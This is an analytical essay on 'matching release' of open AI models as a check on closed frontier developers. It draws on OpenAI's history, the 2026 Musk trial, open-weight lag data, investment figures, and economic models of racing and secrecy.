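OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until gpt-oss. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. The larger gpt-oss model performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, and GPT-5 came out two days later. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it. Releasing gpt-oss put pressure on companies selling cheaper models, but it did not end any company's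 exclusive profit from frontier models.

### Why the promise gave way

OpenAI's plans soon outgrew its donations. According to its published timeline of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI realized by early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July 2017, Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. Musk gave $38 million in total. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 26 times as much, in a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Investors expect a company to have something to sell, and it has less to sell if anyone can download its best model.

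OpenAI also wanted to avoid helping its competitors. It later removed the open-source clause from its certificate of incorporation. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the 2026 trial, OpenAI's side explained that open-sourcing its technology would have sped up competitors' progress. A laboratory that wants to stay ahead of its competitors has this reason for secrecy even if its technology is harmless.

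Sutskever raised the safety concerns within weeks of OpenAI's launch, so they were not an excuse invented later. But they don't explain why Microsoft's license had to be exclusive, and they also suited OpenAI's finances. Selling access through its own servers let OpenAI both block some misuse and earn money, so its behavior doesn't show which reason mattered more. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it had stronger models to sell. It had also trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and had judged the risk of release acceptable.

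A matcher that relies on donations could run into the same funding problem. At the prices Zhang and colleagues estimate, Musk's donations combined would not have paid for one frontier training run. If a matcher turns to investors to cover the rest, those investors lose money when it keeps its promise.

### What the 2026 trial settled

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned the mission he had paid for. At the trial in Oakland, California, he testified that the "open" in the name stood for open source, as Robertson (2026) reported for The Verge. He called the commitment to stay a nonprofit "the whole basis" for his donations. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, and that Musk's real concern was beating Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Brockman testified that he had never heard Musk attach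 a condition to a donation.

KTVU also reports that Brockman answered "No" when asked whether OpenAI had open-sourced any technology while Musk was there. That answer is hard to reconcile with Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing AI systems that OpenAI published in April 2016, almost two years before Musk left.

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said substantial evidence supported the finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so the court did not decide whether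 OpenAI had promised to be open or had broken that promise.

The emails are better evidence of what the founders intended. OpenAI has cited Musk's "Yup" to argue that he knew its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI, and the exchange supports that. But it does not show that the founders had agreed to sell exclusive access. Sutskever wanted to withhold the science because he thought publishing it would be dangerous, and he still expected everyone to share the benefits.

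Outsiders had relied on more than the legal wording. Musk gave money and lent his reputation. Researchers accepted lower pay, and Altman believed the mission motivated them. In February 2016, a candidate earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to accepting a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus at OpenAI. When OpenAI changed course, these people could complain or leave. Musk could also sue, but he filed too late, in 2024. Anyone funding a matcher would do better to specify the trigger, the deadline and what the matcher must publish in the grant agreement.

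### How openness changes the reward for being first

While OpenAI was still publishing much of its work, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) considered what would happen if AI developers released their code and ideas as soon as they practically could. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, first considered a general rule or norm that pushes every developer toward openness. Such a rule or norm would reduce the profit from being the only one with a new idea, and so weaken the incentive to pay for research.

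Some incentives would remain. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator would still be the only one using it for a while. A company can also profit from knowing before others that a technology works, for example by trading on the news. Original research helps a company's staff understand and use other people's discoveries, and the freedom to publish attracts researchers who want to build a reputation. Companies would also waste less money duplicating each other's work. Bostrom concludes that such a rule could speed up or slow down progress.

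If only one developer is open, the others can use its work for free and keep their own secrets. Bostrom thinks this would probably speed up progress, but he cites a 2003 growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist's free inventions can displace so much private research that growth slows. Bostrom is more confident that openness speeds progress when the free work is theory or better methods than when it is a product that competes directly with commercial ones. A matching release is a competing product, so it has a better chance of discouraging private research than OpenAI's early papers did.

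Openness could also make a race less intense by leaving the losers better off. If developers trust that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI whoever builds it first, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety and will find it easier to cooperate. But they have to believe that the winner will still share after it has won.

Bostrom discusses a laboratory that starts out open and closes later, as Sutskever had proposed in January 2016. Such a laboratory gets the early benefits of openness and avoids the later risks. But if it is free to close, it has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI, and that commitment was one of the main reasons to favor openness. Google could read OpenAI's papers in 2016, but it had no assurance that OpenAI would share anything more powerful later, so OpenAI's early openness gave Google little reason to slow down.

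### A crowded frontier

Openness also helps more developers reach the frontier. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which a group must find k separate ideas to build an advanced AI. If each researcher finds any given idea at rate r, n researchers working for y years find them all with probability (1 − e^(−rny))^k.

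Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding any one idea in time, which gives a group of ten a 63 percent chance. If three ideas are missing, the group has a 25 percent chance of finding them all, and the lone researcher has less than one chance in a thousand. If others publish two of the ideas, the group's chance rises to 63 percent and the lone researcher's to about 10 percent. Publication helps both, but it reduces the group's advantage from a factor of almost 300 to a factor of about 7.

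Bostrom worries mainly that the leader in a close race cannot pause without losing its lead. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. If that work takes six months, a developer with a nine-month lead can do it and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind a competitor that skips it. Safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable create the same problem. A developer far ahead can use them for a while, perhaps long enough to negotiate an agreement with others, but one in a close race may lose its lead.

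Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one of them is careless. If each team independently has a 10 percent chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three teams and 88 percent with twenty. Agreements to slow down become harder to reach as the number of teams grows. In the article as published in *Global Policy* in 2017, Bostrom listed as a central concern that openness could lead competitors to accept more existential risk to move faster.

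Bostrom thinks that publishing early does little harm if advanced AI is still far off, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. A matching release would come later, when the capability is at the frontier, and could take away the lead that might have given a careful rival time to pause.

OpenAI's history offers some support for the worry about racing. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified that when Musk left in February 2018, he seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he feared what someone else would do with it. Achiam objected that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that by backing OpenAI, Musk dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition. The commenter understates the competition DeepMind already faced, since Musk had worried in 2015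 that a $100 million budget would look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The commenter also blames openness for an effect that a well-funded secret laboratory could have had too. OpenAI sped up the race partly by publishing, but also by hiring, raising money and eventually selling products.

### Openness as a check on power

OpenAI's founders thought it would be safer if many people had advanced AI. Musk said in 2015 that if everyone had AI, no one person or small group could have "AI superpower." Brockman wrote in March 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. Altman repeated part of the argument at the trial ten years later, testifying that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions.

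Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar case in July 2024. He argued that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that if AI is widely available, governments and other large institutions can use their greater computing power to stop smaller bad actors. He also doubted that secrecy would work against states such as China, because spies can steal a model that fits on a thumb drive.

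Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of advanced AI. He adds that this may matter most to people alive today, who would gain far more from having some share of a very rich future than from turning a small share into a large one. Outsiders who can examine a system may also find dangers that its makers miss, because developers get plenty of feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe.

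But he doubts that many AIs would reliably keep each other in check. Systems built on the same published code may share a flaw that could make them all fail in the same way. Even AIs that balance each other's power need not act in people's interests. The argument also works only if defenders can stop attackers who have the same tools. If an engineered organism is cheap to make and very hard to stop, giving more people the ability to make one increases the danger.

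Sharing algorithms does not distribute power equally, because it makes computing power more important, which favors governments and companies that are already rich. A matching release would let many people use a capability that only the rival had before, but if the rival had far more chips, it could still run many more copies.

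## Open-weight models and investment since 2023

While OpenAI kept its best language models private, other companies released open ones that came close to them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) calls Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Since then, Meta and several Chinese companies have repeatedly released open models about as capable as closed models released a few months earlier.

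None of these companies promised to match a competitor, but by 2025 anyone funding a new closed model could expect an open equivalent before long. Spending still grew faster each year, which suggests that this expectation was not enough to deter investment.

### How long open models take to catch up

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The lag is the time between the day the public could first use a closed model with at least the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about as well. Several other flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind.

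| Open-weight model | Developer | Release | Lag at release | Share of its lifetime income the closed model had already earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days | 61% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days | 47% |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days | 83% |

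The last column is a rough calculation that again assumes a constant market size and Zhang and colleagues' 7 percent weekly decline. Under these assumptions, Amazon's release came too late to threaten more than about a sixth of the income of the model it matched.

Between open releases, the lag grows by a day every day. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Moonshot had released nothing better. The strongest closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. No open model had yet matched Fable 5.2, so the lag behind it was still unknown.

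Other measurements give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months from Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of capabilities. Mozilla also estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

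The gap between open and closed models has closed unevenly in the past. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each, a closed developer jumped ahead with an advance that others then worked out how to copy. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. Even if that trend continues, a new advance could therefore open the gap again.

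All these measurements start from a closed model's public release, though its developer may have reached the same level earlier. That is the right starting point for estimating lost sales, since a company can't sell a model it hasn't released. But a developer that uses a private model for its own research, or a government that uses one for defense, benefits from it for longer than the measured lag.

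Two models with equal scores can also differ in usefulness. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5, a closed model, scored 92 Elo points higher than Kimi K3, an open one, on professional work graded by experts. By the usual formula for Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess, graders would prefer the closed model's work about 63 percent of the time. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, mainly for lack of good tools.

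Open models can also be expensive to run. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that running Kimi K3 well takes Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. Most customers would have to rent access from a hosting company, so for many of them a real substitute arrives later than the measured lag suggests.

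### Who gains from opening a model

In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, a developer cares about its lead over its best competitor, so it opens its work only if that adds more to its own position than to the competitor's. Let dⱼ be developer j's progress if nobody opens anything. If developer i opens its work, outside contributions and a better reputation add δᵢ to its own progress, and the release adds Δᵢⱼ to the progress of each competitor j. When everyone else stays closed, opening pays if

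δᵢ > max(dⱼ + Δᵢⱼ) − max(dⱼ),

where each maximum is taken over i's competitors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A has 100 points of progress, B has 95 and C has 70. Each would gain 5 points from opening its work. Opening A's work would also add 8 points to B and 20 to C. Opening B's would add 8 to A and 15 to C. Opening C's would add only 1 to A and 2 to B, because C is so far behind.

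| Developer | Lead over best competitor if all stay closed | Lead if this developer alone opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | −5 | −8 |
| C | −30 | −26 |

Only C gains from opening. Its progress rises to 75 and A's to 101, so its deficit to A shrinks by 4 points. A and B still prefer to stay closed after C has opened, so the situation is stable.

A matcher would be in B's position, or even closer to the leader. Suppose B catches up with A at 100 points. If B then opens its work, it rises to 105 and A rises to 108, so B falls 3 points behind. B would keep a promise to match only if something else outweighed that loss, such as a grant of computing power or a penalty for breaking the promise.

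A developer may also prefer to open only part of its work, for example by publishing weights but keeping training methods private. Suppose that opening everything would add 3 points to B but 53 to C, which has much more to learn. If A opens half, it rises to 102.5 while B and C both reach 96.5, so its lead grows from 5 points to 6. If A opens everything, C overtakes it.

The model leaves out money, and developers may open their work for reasons unrelated to their lead. It also treats the gains from openness as fixed, although they depend on policy. Mladenovic and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act exempts open developers from some rules, which saves them money they can spend on research, and that these exemptions do not necessarily account for a developer's position in the race.

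### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta's behavior in 2026 fits the model well. It had openly released the Llama models while trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. In October 2026 it announced Muse Wonder, a closed model. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which performed worse than open models that Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai had released that summer. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open was probably an earlier Muse Spark model with extra safety training.

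Meta thus kept its frontier model closed and opened a weaker one. The open model's license also limits how companies can use it to compete. Any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in products. Lambert reports that other open developers have similar clauses so they can claim a share of the revenue when hosting companies resell their models.

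According to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder. Such a company gives up little income by opening a model. But Meta still kept its best one closed, which suggests that it cared about its lead as well as its immediate sales.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were all behind the American leaders when they released their main open models. The releases brought them customers and investment. The News International's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Sparks $30B Valuation Race* (2026) reports that Moonshot's valuation passed $20 billion after it announced Kimi K3. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than any Western one before Meta and the American company Reflection released theirs in October.

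The Chinese companies may also have political reasons to stay open. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal story, notes that Xi Jinping has said China supports the open development of AI. If government support is their main reason for releasing weights, these companies might continue even after catching up, but they may stop if they release them mainly because they are behind. DeepSeek has already begun charging more for its own service, raising the price of output from its models by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6 in August 2026. Mozilla describes this as the first increase in the list price of an open model.

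### Falling prices and growing revenue

Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by about two thirds a year. Zhang and colleagues, who adjust for differences in quality between models, find a similar fall of 71 percent a year.

Most of this fall came from new models rather than price cuts on old ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek was selling its V3 and R1 models for about a tenth of what established developers charged. Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices barely moved in the following eight weeks. In February, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accounted for 83 percent of customer spending on the OpenRouter marketplace, although Anthropic had not cut its price. The model lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its next one.

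DeepSeek-R1 therefore did little immediate damage to the leading closed model, at least on OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues explain this bluntly by saying that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are different, because these models can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that Anthropic makes its money from. (An agentic task is one in which the model carries out many steps on its own.)

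By August 2026, customers were using open models heavily. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights. Some companies use both open and closed models. For example, InternetUA reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for simpler ones. Patience argues that open models can limit what closed developers charge even without winning much of the market, as in jessicata's pricing example.

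Closed developers' revenue still grew quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $10 billion in mid-2025. Patience reports that it was about $50 billion by October 2026, though earlier reports had put it at $70 billion. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third, when its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent.

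Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 147 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released. Competition from open models may have contributed, but these totals don't show how much. Few companies of that size could keep more than doubling every quarter, and Anthropic also faced new closed models.

### How investors reacted

Investors took open models seriously as a threat to profits. According to InternetUA, American technology shares fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, then recovered once OpenAI, Anthropic and others had announced investments worth billions of dollars. Zhang and colleagues cite a Bloomberg column from February 7, 2025, less than three weeks after R1's release, which put the combined spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for that year at about $325 billion.

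Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. The next day the Nasdaq index fell 1.4 percent, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Stocks Fall as China AI Breakthrough Raises Concerns Over Tech Market* (2026). Nvidia fell 2.8 percent and the main Taipei index fell 6.5 percent, according to OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). In *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), the market analyst Tony Sycamore says that estimates of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by a combined $314 billion.

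Some of this fall probably had other causes. Shares in AI companies were already volatile, and South Korea's main index had dropped 8.9 percent in one day earlier that week. The fall in estimated valuations is also weaker evidence than a fall in share prices, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. In October, according to Patience, some investors still expected Anthropic to be worth $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion when it went public, although bankers had suggested $2 trillion.

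Z.ai, another open developer, suffered one of the largest losses. Its shares fell by almost 40 percent in two trading days after the announcement, Li (李) reports in *月之暗面引爆AI交易变局，盘点新格局下的赢家与输家*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Investors had regarded Z.ai as China's best developer of open models, so Kimi K3 was a closer substitute for its products than for Anthropic's. Li also quotes a Morningstar analyst who doubted that American companies and government agencies would adopt foreign open-weight models just to save money.

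Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 18 despite the fall in its share price. It had probably done most of the work on that model before Moonshot's announcement, so the release is weak evidence of whether Z.ai will invest less in future models.

### Investment rose

The largest cloud companies' capital spending, mostly on data centers and their equipment, grew fivefold between 2023 and 2026. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The 2026 total includes a forecast for the end of the year.

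| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | Llama 2 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | Llama 3.1 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Muse Spark Open |

The companies kept raising their spending plans during 2026. In February, four of them expected to spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). On April 29, Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would each spend billions more than they had planned. Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* put the new total for the largest technology companies at $725 billion.

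IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about three quarters of the spending forecast for 2026 would pay for AI infrastructure. Some of the increase came from higher prices. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion to more expensive components. If price increases made up the same share of every company's spending, the 2026 total excluding them would still be more than 60 percent above the 2025 total.

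Capital spending is also a poor measure of investment in exclusive capabilities, because open and closed models run in the same data centers. A cloud company can earn money renting out chips whether its customers run Claude or Kimi. Free models may even increase demand for data centers if they lead people to use more AI. Investors in Chinese chipmakers seem to have expected this, since those companies' shares rose after Kimi K3 was announced.

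Spending on research computing is a better measure, because it pays for developing new models. Zhang and colleagues use estimates collected by Epoch AI for the two leading closed developers. In 2025, the year DeepSeek-R1 was released, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion, about double its 2024 total, and Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, nearly triple its 2024 total.

R1 was a weak test of deterrence if few customers could use it in place of a closed model. Kimi K3 was a better substitute, but it came out in July 2026, after companies had set their budgets for the year. Any effect on the next generation of closed models might take longer to appear. Meta's launch of Muse Wonder in October shows at least that one company was still willing to release a new closed frontier model, though Meta must have begun work on it well before July.

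### Closed rivals match each other faster

Open models did not stop investment partly because closed models lose their value quickly anyway. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a new version of a closed model has to earn back its value within about four months. Open models take about that long to catch up on average, and by then competing closed models have taken many of the new version's customers.

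In a simulation of release timing, two equal developers decide each month whether to release a new version. If a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year, one or two months after the other. If it costs 4 to 6 percent, each releases a little more than once a year, five or six months after its rival. In the real data, the leading developer's frontier releases typically came one week after a rival's. By the time an open equivalent of a model arrives three months later, closed competitors have therefore often already matched or overtaken that model.

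Companies keep investing because what they learn from one model helps them build the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model version loses 96 percent of its revenue share in a year, while a developer's technical lead shrinks by only 40 to 50 percent. On most of their assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic did not earn enough in 2025 to cover both the cost of running their models and the models' loss of value. Their investors were paying for a position in later markets. To reduce the value of that position, a matcher would have to convince investors that it would match the later models too.

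A promise to match would threaten a larger share of a model's lifetime income in markets where customers stay with a model for longer, provided that they would switch to the free equivalent. In programming, a frontier model's share of use on OpenRouter halves in about nine weeks. In role-play, where people use AI models to act out stories, it takes about seven months. If these declines continued in markets of constant size, a matching open release after 120 days would threaten about a quarter of a programming model's lifetime income and two thirds of a role-play model's.

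Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the halving of the gap between open models and the frontier raises the market share of free and open alternatives from 19 to 39 percent. In their model, buyers gain the equivalent of 18 to 49 percent of their annual spending on AI models, depending on how sensitive they are to price. Closed developers incur a loss and capture a smaller share of the value their improvements create.

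This supports the basic idea of matching release, since it gives closed developers less to gain from a better model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, if competitors' plans stay the same, developers already invest less than is best for society, and that better open models widen the shortfall. But they do not count the harm a dangerous capability could do. If that harm is large enough, the lower investment could be a benefit.

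### What could separate the causes

Investment rose even though developers had good reason to expect open equivalents within two to six months. A promise to match new capabilities with open releases after a similar lag would probably have failed to stop investment in the same market. But the rise doesn't show that open models had no deterrent effect, because companies might have invested even more without them. It also doesn't show that open models caused the increase, although some companies may have invested to escape competition.

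Demand was growing very quickly. OpenRouter processed 12 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week by October 2026. Such growth can hide a large deterrent effect. Suppose open models cut the income a company expects from its next model by 40 percent, but the market triples. The company still expects 1.8 times as much income as before, so it invests more, though less than it would have without open models.

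Cheaper and more efficient hardware would have reduced the price of AI even if nobody had published weights. Rivalry between the United States and China may also have increased investment, because governments and companies wanted to avoid depending on the other country's technology. The same rivalry encouraged Chinese developers to publish their work. Open releases and private spending could therefore have risen together without either causing the other.

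Comparing capabilities would help to separate these causes. Mozilla found that open models had caught up with closed ones in some kinds of programming but were still behind in professional knowledge work. If a free equivalent deters investment, closed developers should have shifted research away from the capabilities that open models had matched and toward the others. Growth in overall demand and cheaper chips would affect both sets of capabilities, so they would not explain such a shift. To test this, researchers would need each developer's spending by capability before and after each open release, but no developer publishes those figures.

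Data on new companies would be just as useful. A few very large companies that already have customers, data centers and other income dominate the totals. Newcomers with one product have more to fear from a free equivalent, and investors may have quietly turned many of them down. Venture capital firms know which proposals they rejected and why. Comparing their decisions just before and after an unexpected release such as Kimi K3 would show whether the release discouraged them from investing.

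Even with such data, the open releases since 2023 would differ from a promise to match a rival, because their developers chose when to publish and usually stayed behind the frontier. A matcher that reliably reached its rival's level within a few weeks would leave the rival much less time to profit, but it would have to catch up faster than any developer in Raschka's comparison.

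## Hiding capabilities from those who would match them

A promise of matching release gives rivals a reason to hide new capabilities. The matcher can respond only to capabilities it knows about, so a rival that keeps one secret can go on using it without prompting the release of an equivalent.

### Selling or hiding

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival reaches a capability that nobody else will reach independently for 360 days. The rival could earn $10 million a day by selling access, or $3 million a day by using the capability only internally. If the capability becomes public, a matcher will release a free equivalent 90 days later, and the rival will then earn nothing more from it.

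| What the rival does | Income over 360 days |
|---|---|
| Sells at once, with no matcher | $3,600 million |
| Sells at once, with a match after 90 days | $900 million |
| Uses it internally throughout | $1,080 million |
| Uses it internally for 270 days, then sells it for 90 | $1,710 million |

The rival would sell the capability at once if nobody had promised to match it with an open release. Given such a promise, the rival earns most by hiding the capability at first and selling it later, so that the open release comes just as others would have caught up anyway. If the capability cost $1.4 billion to develop, the promise would deter a rival that had to reveal it immediately but not one that could hide it.

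A faster matcher makes hiding more attractive. Let p be the daily income from selling, h the daily income from internal use, L the lag and T the time until others catch up. Hiding throughout earns more than selling at once if hT is greater than pL. If the lag were 120 days instead of 90, selling at once would earn $1,200 million, more than hiding throughout.

Hiding is riskier than the table suggests, because a real developer doesn't know when others will catch up. If a closed competitor released an equivalent on day 180, the rival that was hiding its capability would have earned only $540 million and lost its chance to be the only seller. The leading developers in Zhang and colleagues' data typically released frontier models within about a week of each other, so few of them could safely wait nine months. A developer with a long lead is the most tempted to hide, and is also the one a matcher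 most needs to watch.

Whether a developer would hide a capability also depends on what the capability is for. A chatbot earns little without customers, but a trading firm can profit from better forecasts without telling anyone how it makes them. An intelligence agency would want to hide a new way of breaking into computers even if nobody had promised to match it.

AI research may be the most important private use, because a developer can use one model to help build the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic also sells models, so it doesn't keep all its capabilities private, but the speed-up suggests that internal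 use alone can be worth a lot.

### Large inventions and partial disclosure

Firms often prefer secrecy even without the threat of a matching open release. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) cites research in which firms typically rated secrecy as more effective than patents. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, explain why this might be especially true of large inventions.

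In their model, a firm finds a cheaper way to make its product, and its one competitor can't see how much cheaper. The firm decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to explain. A fuller explanation convinces the competitor that the firm's costs are low, so the competitor produces less. But the competitor can also copy whatever the firm explains, at the risk of paying damages if the firm has a patent.

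The table applies their formulas to invented numbers. The old method costs $50 a unit, no customer would pay more than $100, and a competitor that copies a patented method expects to pay 10 percent of its revenue in damages.

| Firm's new cost | Cost the competitor could reach from the firm's explanation | Does the firm patent? |
|---|---|---|
| $47 | $47 | Yes |
| $35 | $40 | Yes |
| $20 | $41 | No |

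The firm can explain the small invention in full, because the competitor won't risk paying damages to save $3. The competitor does copy the medium invention, and the expected damages work like a license fee. With the largest invention, the firm earns so much from its own cost advantage that it gives up the patent and explains less than a third of the saving. Giving up the right to damages also signals that the invention is large.

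This last result holds only when legal protection is weak. If the expected damages are more than a third of the competitor's revenue, the firm patents even its largest inventions. Anton and Yao also assume that the competitor does no research of its own, whereas a matcher does.

An AI model used inside a company resembles a cheaper production method, so Anton and Yao's model gives some reason to expect developers to keep their largest advances mostly secret. However, the firm in their model wants its competitor to know that it has a large advantage. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have had this motive when it let journalists describe its moving assembly line between 1913 and 1915. A promise of matching release makes such publicity risky, because evidence of a large advance could trigger the release. The rival would have to hide that the capability exists, as well as how it works.

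### When rivals can see each other's progress

Making every developer's progress public would solve the matcher's problem, but it could make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team's enmity, e, ranges from 0, if it doesn't mind another team succeeding, to 1, if it minds that as much as a disaster.

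Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both cases, risk is lowest when neither team knows either team's capability. When both capabilities are public, the leader sees how close the other team is and gives up as much safety as it needs to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, a team takes large risks only if that capability is low. Public information is safer than private only when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the second row.

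A matching release could increase the danger by narrowing the gap between the leader and its rivals. In the public version of the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, reducing the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent.

The teams in this model choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms continuously adjust their speed, either racing or keeping to the pace of safety research, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so each may hold back as long as it sees the other doing the same.

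In one version, each firm sees the other's capabilities only after a fixed delay. If safety research advances at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed research before the other can respond. The firms can't sustain restraint at any delay if the danger is low, but they can at every delay if it is high enough. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is below a limit that rises with the danger.

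Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model brings neither profit nor risk until its developer deploys it. A developer that uses a private model for research benefits before deploying it, so hiding the model is probably more tempting than their result implies. An accident could also happen before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

Their model is closer to matching release, because a matcher watches and responds. But the danger Armstrong and colleagues describe should limit what the matcher asks to see. It needs to know when a rival has crossed the agreed threshold. A running public score of how close every developer is could encourage the leaders to cut safety, and the matcher doesn't need one.

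### What closed developers keep private

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for the company's Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic might have held it back because it is specialized for internal work, because it is too dangerous to release, or because Anthropic worries that releasing it would speed up other developers.

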